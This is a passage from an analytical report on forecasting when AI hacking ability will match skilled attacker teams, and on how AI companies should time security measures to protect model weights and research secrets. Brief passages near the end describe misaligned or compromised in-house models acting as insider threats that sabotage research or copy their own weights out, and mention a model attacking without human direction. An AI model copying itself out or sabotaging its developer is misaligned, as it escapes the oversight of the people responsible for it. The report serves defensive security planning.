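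Companies and governments could also deliberately slow growth. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown. Withholding a release delays attackers who rely on public services, but it need not slow development. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterward. A six-month halt in training at every leading company would delay the date by at most about six months, and by less if researchers kept improving their methods during the halt.

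Four to six months per doubling is still a sensible range for hacking through 2027, and if the pace falls outside it, faster looks more likely than slower. After 2027, AI self-improvement and limits on computing power could matter a lot more, so assuming a steady rate is much harder to justify.

### How errors combine

The shifts in the first table can't simply be added together, because errors in the start, the target and the reliability all change the number of doublings, which is then multiplied by the doubling time. A forecaster who combines a 2,000-hour target, 80% reliability, a doubling time of 9.8 months and a seven-month wait for open weights gets August 2036, whereas adding the four separate shifts would give July 2034.

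The earliest date, November 2026, comes from combining a 10.5-hour start, a 40-hour target and a doubling time of 4.7 months (own arithmetic). That date has already passed. A range from last month to 2036 is of little use, and most of its width comes from mixing different questions. It is reasonable to forecast both when a state's hackers can hand week-long tasks to AI and when a gang can run year-long tasks with an open-weight model, but the two forecasts should have separate distributions.

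The same error in the doubling time also shifts the dates of more distant targets further. An error of one month moves the 40-hour date by less than four months, the 192-hour date by six and the 2,000-hour date by more than nine. The shape of growth also matters more for distant targets. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 192-hour date comes 7 months earlier and the 2,000-hour date 18 months earlier (own arithmetic).

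Published error bands can leave out most of this uncertainty. The bands in *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, reflect only which models are in the fit. The study also follows METR's rule of omitting models with 50% time horizons above 16 hours from the fit. This excludes unreliable measurements, but also the models most likely to show whether growth has changed.

### Ranges by tier and attacker

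The next table gives separate ranges, all starting from AISI's eight-hour horizon in April 2026. The early date assumes that the work divides into 40-hour pieces and that the horizon doubles every four months. The middle date assumes 192-hour pieces and a doubling every five months. The late date assumes that the longest piece is one person's full share of the tier's work and that the horizon doubles every six months. For attackers using open-weight models, the dates are 4, 5.5 and 7 months later.

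| Staffing matched | Attacker | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Lone professional with an open-weight model | September 2027 | August 2028 | January 2030 |
| OC4 | Criminal gang with an open-weight model | May 2027 | August 2028 | November 2030 |
| OC4 | State with the newest public model | January 2027 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| OC4 | The same state, if it needs 80% reliability | January 2028 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
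| OC5, headcount only | Leading state with the newest public model | January 2027 | March 2028 | January 2031 |

This report calculated these scenarios, which are not probability intervals and cover only labor. The lone professional's early date is later than the gang's because the price of AI labor must first fall to $1.50 per expert-hour, which takes until September 2027 if prices fall tenfold a year. Using the 3.6-month doubling time reported for software would bring the early dates forward by at most about two months. Since eight hours is a lower bound, every date that does not depend on price could also be earlier.

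The attacker's tier affects the date less than the reliability the attacker needs. If the work divides into week-long or month-long pieces, the same model can do the pieces of an OC3, OC4 or OC5 operation, and the larger operations only need more copies. The middle date is 14 months later for the state that needs 80% reliability than for the one that accepts 50%. That gap may be too long, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so its 80% horizon may already have been near eight hours.

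Zhang notes that patient attackers can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. An intelligence agency with years to spend may therefore be able to use a less reliable model than a gang that needs money this month. But the same agency may have only one chance at a well-monitored target. A useful forecast gives a range of dates and states the tier, the attacker, the longest piece of work and the reliability it assumes, so that readers who disagree with an assumption can recalculate the date.

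### Crossing a threshold before a test can show it

The earliest dates in the table, in January 2027, are only weeks away. They require a horizon of 40 hours, which is still well beyond AISI's longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours. Confirming a 192-hour horizon would require tasks of about that length that the best models sometimes fail. Timing three experts on each of 20 such tasks would take about 11,500 expert-hours and cost more than $1 million at $100 an hour (own arithmetic). Each expert would need at least a month per task.

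Building the tests also takes about as long as the time horizon takes to double. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardened range, Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Neither Astra model failed a run that it finished, so the range did not establish an upper limit for either. If horizons double every 4.7 months and researchers learn of a capability eight months after a developer first has it, the best horizon is already more than three times as long as the one they report (own arithmetic).

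A good test result can also make people think a threshold has been crossed when it hasn't. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router in the test range also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the NCSC that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or show that it could evade a capable security team.

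Tests on real software still leave room to measure progress. In FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy level, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Success rates did not fall steadily from Easy to Hard, so the levels can't easily be converted into hours. Still, a first Elite success would be a clearer sign of progress than another perfect score on a saturated test.

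## Using the dates to plan security at AI companies

A security team can work backward from a forecast crossing date to the last month in which it can start building:

latest start = early plausible crossing date + access delay − build time

A state that hosts the developer or can steal its newest model has no access delay, so the latest start depends only on the crossing date and the build time (own arithmetic).

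| Crossing date | 12-month build | 36-month build | 60-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Late 2026 | Late 2024 | Late 2022 |
| Late 2028 | Late 2027 | Late 2025 | Late 2023 |

As of December 2026, a company that expects a late-2027 crossing and needs 12 months to build its security has to start immediately. If it needs 36 months, it should have started in late 2024, or in late 2025 if it expects a late-2028 crossing. A one-year error in the build time shifts the latest start date by a year, as does a one-year error in the crossing date.

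A company that has missed its latest start date should still begin. If the crossing comes in late 2027, a 36-month build that starts now would leave the company exposed for two years, and each month of delay would add another.

The access delay estimated earlier for a criminal gang is three to ten months, depending on the route. The date ranges for gangs with open-weight models already include a delay, so a planner who starts from those dates shouldn't add it again.

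### Why the early end of the range counts for more

A company that finishes its defenses too early spends money on guards and new hardware, and slows its research, before it needs to. If it finishes too late, attackers may steal its model weights, and it can't undo the theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

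Suppose each month of being early costs E, and each month of being late costs L in expected losses. The total expected cost is lowest if the defenses are ready on the date for which

probability that the crossing has already happened = E ÷ (E + L)

If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the company should aim for the median date. If it is three times as bad, the company should aim for the date with a 25% chance that the crossing has already happened, and if it is nine times as bad, for the date with a 10% chance (own arithmetic). The ranges given earlier are scenarios without probabilities, so each company has to estimate its own 10% date.

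The ratio also differs between defenses. Faster software updates are a small burden, so a company should have them ready by a very early forecast date. Cutting off most researchers from the weights is a much larger burden, which is a reason to aim closer to the median date. Stolen weights also lose value as newer models overtake them, so the harm from being late is large but limited.

### How long the defenses take to build

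RAND doesn't estimate how long SL4 as a whole would take to build, but the measures it lists don't look quick to implement. At SL4, a company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and builds the protections into specialized hardware, which may require changing how it sets up data centers. It also needs four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network for stored weights, and RAND thinks companies will probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

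RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending much on the next, but it makes an exception for a company that has to climb several levels within a few years. That company may need to start the slowest measures from the higher levels at the same time as the easier ones.

Dean's estimate of 12 months from SL3 to SL5 is much shorter, but it assumes the unusual conditions of the AI 2027 scenario, in which China has stolen a leading American model, the US government treats security as a top priority, and AI systems are reaching superhuman skill in cybersecurity. Dean's version of SL5 is also easier to meet in one respect, because it requires a 95% chance that an attempt to steal the weights in under two months fails, while RAND's OC5 attackers have years.

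Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops. The consensus was that companies would likely need government help to reach SL5, and there was some consensus that it would take top-priority help and more than six months. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than their colleagues, so the poll is weak evidence for any particular number, but it still makes a plan that allows less than six months hard to defend.

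AI companies have recently improved their security much more slowly than Dean's 12 months for two levels. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for weights in December 2024. Two years later, security assessments placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at roughly SL3. If these judgments are comparable, the companies took about two years to rise one level. RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly at each level.

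### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants to shorten the time between a company's decision to adopt Security Level 5 (SL5) and the day its defenses work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard. Its goal is for AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also by the group, gives a target of three to six months. About 100 specialists, including security engineers from the leading AI companies, work on the technical side of the project.

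The draft concentrates on measures that a company can't add at short notice, such as secure buildings and hardware. For example, SL5 needs AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and current commercial chips don't meet that requirement. New security features take years to develop, so companies have to approach chipmakers while the chips are still in early design.

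The option would split the 36-month build time into preparation and activation without shortening it. If preparation takes 30 months and activation six, a company that expects a late-2028 crossing should have started preparing at the end of 2025 but can wait until mid-2028 to activate (own arithmetic). This lets the company put off the most disruptive changes until it has better evidence about the crossing date.

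Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program with the same aim, covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with AI companies. This is progress, but a prototype is still far from a data center that can train a leading model. The Task Force thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

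### Which defenses weaken as labor gets cheap

A company that can't finish a whole level in time has to choose what to build first. One sensible criterion is how much each defense relies on attackers being short of skilled labor. The sorting in this table is the report's own.

| Defense | Effect of cheap attacker labor |
|---|---|
| Slow patching | Attackers can turn a published fix into a working exploit before the company installs it |
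| Monitoring at human speed | Attackers can act, or set off false alarms, faster than staff can investigate |
| Obscurity | Attackers can afford to map an unfamiliar system in detail |
| Layers of ordinary software | Attackers can afford to search every layer for flaws |
| Limits on outgoing data | Extra labor does not make the connection any faster |
| Isolated networks | Attackers still need a person, a device or a mistake to reach the network |
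| Fewer people with access | Attackers have fewer employees to deceive, bribe or impersonate |

Slow patching is already dangerous against human attackers. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. AI could also expose companies that patch reasonably quickly. If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit from a published fix, a company that installs fixes within 14 days is never exposed to it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the same company is exposed for up to 12 days per fix. Ten such fixes a year would expose it for up to 120 days (own arithmetic).

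Extra layers of software help less if AI makes each one easier to break. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting through each layer has a 9% chance against SL3's two layers and a 0.8% chance against SL4's four. If AI doubles the chance per layer to 60%, those figures rise to 36% and 13% (own arithmetic, treating the layers as independent). Four layers would then protect the weights less well than two did before. Real layers may share weaknesses, especially if one AI model can find the flaws in all of them.

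The benefit of reducing the number of people with access depends much less on the attacker's labor. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could interact with its model weights, and that about 0.5% of the staff with access to sensitive information were compromised. If each employee is independently compromised at that rate, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one compromised person, while the chance would be 63% for a group of 200 and 14% for a group of 30 (own calculation).

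Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a compromise, RAND suggests that researchers work with the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult. This would preserve more productivity than cutting access, but a well-staffed attacker could study the software for flaws.

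### How a limit on outgoing data works

Model weights are large, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data can leave the place where it stores them:

minimum time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data limit

Dean uses two terabytes as the size of a leading model's weights. The next table shows how long copying them would take under three limits (own arithmetic), if the thief can use the entire limit and a token of text takes up four bytes.

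| Limit per second | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if compressed to a quarter | Text the limit allows per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 megabytes | 14 hours | 3.5 hours | 10 million tokens |
| 1 megabyte | 23 days | 6 days | 250,000 tokens |
| 100 kilobytes | 231 days | 58 days | 25,000 tokens |

A thousand more hackers, human or AI, can't shorten these times unless they find a way around the limit. The delay also gives defenders more chances to notice the theft. If they have a 2% chance of spotting it each day, they would catch it 37% of the time over 23 days and 99% of the time over 231 days (own arithmetic).

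The table may also help explain why RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about these limits. Some thought the limits incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A company that uses a model mainly for its own research could plausibly work within a limit of 250,000 tokens per second, but a company that serves millions of customers from the same data center may need a limit so high that a thief could copy the weights overnight.

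Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send. A company could reduce those outputs by removing the model's written-out reasoning from its answers before sending them. Anything too large for the connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

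A limit protects only the copies behind it, and an attacker with cheap labor can search for a second copy on a less secure server or for a forgotten connection. Smaller models and better compression also shorten the copying time, so the company has to recalculate the limit for each new model.

Isolating the weights also can't prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, because distillation uses the ordinary answers that a company sells. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A company can avoid exposing its most capable model to distillation by using it only internally.

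### Research secrets need a different plan

Dean defines a serious leak of research secrets as the loss of one of the month's ten most important kilobytes. Two terabytes is two billion times that amount, and even the limit of 100 kilobytes per second would let one kilobyte out in a hundredth of a second (own arithmetic). Employees can also reproduce many secrets from memory, which no data limit can prevent.

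Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their scheme around compartmentalization, dividing the research so that few people know a complete technique. They identify 44 attack methods and propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five attacker tiers. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. ISL3 adds formal classification, separate compartments and controls on insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

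Companies are left to decide which insights deserve which security level. That seems sensible, because protecting everything at ISL5 would make ordinary research very difficult. But a company then has to rank its secrets before it can plan, and a technique that looks minor today could turn out to be important.

Even amateurs may be able to steal research secrets. Dean's example is a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. A company that considers its techniques valuable should therefore already be dividing access to them, even if it doesn't expect AI labor to match an OC4 team until 2030.

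### If states can already get in

One could object that the crossing date changes little, because the most capable states already have the hackers they need. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below, an ordinary OC4 operation should already have a good chance against them. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that neither company fully meets SL3.

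The objection is largely right for the few most capable states. A company that needs protection from them is already late under any of the forecasts, and it should start building defenses without waiting for a better estimate. But ynet also points out that the reporting contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. States may have stolen models in secret, held back because of the diplomatic risk, or assigned their best people to more urgent targets. AI labor would change the situation most if the last explanation is correct.

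Even a leading cyber power has to divide its roughly 100 OC4 operations a year among AI companies, foreign ministries, weapons makers and other targets. If AI labor let a state run 500 such operations, it could add targets that had been too low a priority. The risk of being targeted would probably change most for smaller AI companies and the suppliers of larger ones.

The number of states able to run OC4 operations could also grow. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, five attempts would give a 23% chance of at least one theft, and twenty would give a 64% chance (own arithmetic, assuming the attempts are independent). Stronger OC3 operations by criminal gangs would matter most to companies that barely meet SL3.

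A company's own models could also be intruders, and they have no access delay. The company may have given them access to important systems, and the Hugging Face breach showed that models can attack without a human directing them.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat, but they expect the defenses against states to overlap substantially with those needed against models. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data slows a model that tries to copy its own weights as much as it slows a foreign spy. For this threat, a company should base its planning on when its internal models reach a capability, because a forecast about public models will give a date that is too late.

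### What companies have committed to

Companies' published thresholds for dangerous hacking ability mostly describe what a model could do for an attacker. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared them in January 2026:

- OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.
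- Anthropic's threshold, in a version of its policy that it has since rewritten, was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks.
- Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Microsoft's to one of low to medium skill.
- Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, such as automated attacks on hardened networks.
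- xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not specified any hacking thresholds.

OpenAI's definition is the most relevant to labor, since a shortage of skilled staff is one of those bottlenecks. None of these definitions gives a headcount or specifies how the company's defenses should change once its attackers have such a model.

RAND noted in 2024 that companies often define their safety levels by the attackers a model should withstand. Such a promise is ambiguous if it does not specify the attackers' tools. A company could fix this by promising, for example, to withstand a ten-person group with $1 million and the best publicly available model. The commitment would then become stricter as better models are released, without anyone rewriting it.

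In their latest statements, the companies describe their efforts more than their results. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of computers for development, according to ynet. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic also called for more investment against state-backed attackers and for cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

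Delaying training by six weeks sets a company back in a close race, so Anthropic's step is more convincing than a general statement of priorities. But as reported, neither company named a security level it will reach or a date for reaching it, so outsiders can't use the companies' plans in the formula for the latest start.

### Who could enforce a standard

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It describes four ways to raise security at AI companies.

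| Approach | Who takes part | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | Low | Low |

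Mitch and colleagues find that the first approach has the greatest potential to set and enforce measures that can stop state attackers. It is also likely to be slow, because it requires a new law and a new institute within the Department of Commerce. If lawmakers and regulators took two years and companies then needed 36 months to comply, the effective build time would be 60 months, and work would have had to start by late 2023 to be ready for a late-2028 crossing (own arithmetic).

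The voluntary approaches could start sooner. One option is to give AI developers more access to government penetration testing and personnel vetting. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5, and government vetting would help with that. A government that eventually wants binding standards could offer this help while it writes them.

### What defenders can do with AI

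Defenders can use AI labor too, and a developer has the advantage of getting its own models before most attackers do. If it keeps a new model internal for three months before release, it can spend those months using the model to search its own code for flaws. It loses this advantage if it hasn't fixed those flaws by the time it releases the model.

AI should help most with the defenses that cheap attacker labor weakens. It can test and install fixes faster and read every alert instead of a sample. RAND's SL4 already calls for a security team that can discover zero-days and for automated attempts to steal the company's own weights, both of which take a lot of skilled labor.

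AI speeds up construction and hardware supply much less than software work. Suppose a 36-month build consists of 12 months of software work followed by 24 months of construction and procurement. If AI doubles the speed of the software work, the build still takes 30 months, and even if the software work took no time, the build would take 24 months (own arithmetic). A company therefore shouldn't assume that better AI will let it start much later.

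Defensive AI systems also create new risks because they need broad access. An attacker who takes control of one gets that access, and a misaligned model would already have it. Thiergart and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to manipulate AI systems. Until that changes, it would be unwise to let a single AI system both watch the network and approve what leaves it.

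### Triggers instead of dates

A company that distrusts all the forecasts could tie its plan to something it can observe, such as by starting to build SL4 security when the best model reaches a certain horizon on hacking tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that companies know when they are approaching them. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain factors and updates their probabilities as new information arrives. The plan would then depend less on one test, though the company would still have to choose the probability at which to act.

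Triggers easily come too late, because the build starts only after someone has measured and reported the result. To leave enough time, the company has to set the trigger well below the horizon it fears:

trigger horizon = required horizon ÷ 2^((build time + reporting delay) ÷ doubling time)

I calculated the triggers below assuming a required horizon of 192 hours, a doubling time of five months and reports that arrive eight months late.

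| Build time | Reported horizon that should trigger it |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 28 hours |
| 12 months | 12 hours |
| 36 months | 26 minutes |

A horizon trigger is useless for a 36-month build because the trigger would be 26 minutes, which the best models passed long ago. The 12-hour trigger is hard to use because the longest task in AISI's test is also 12 hours, so the test can't clearly show when a model has passed it. Using a trigger doesn't remove the need for a forecast, since the company has to assume a doubling time to set it.

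A company could instead test its own defenses by giving its newest model an OC3 group's budget and seeing whether it can steal a dummy file the size of the model's weights. If the model succeeds, the company has a clear reason to act and can see which defense failed. If it fails, the company learns less, because a human team might do better with the same model, and the company might have set up the test badly. The test also needs strong isolation, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

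Secure buildings and chips take so long to deliver that a company has to order them based on the forecast dates, before any useful trigger could occur. It can wait for a trigger before taking the most disruptive steps, such as cutting researchers' access or disconnecting a network, if it has rehearsed them and knows how long they take.
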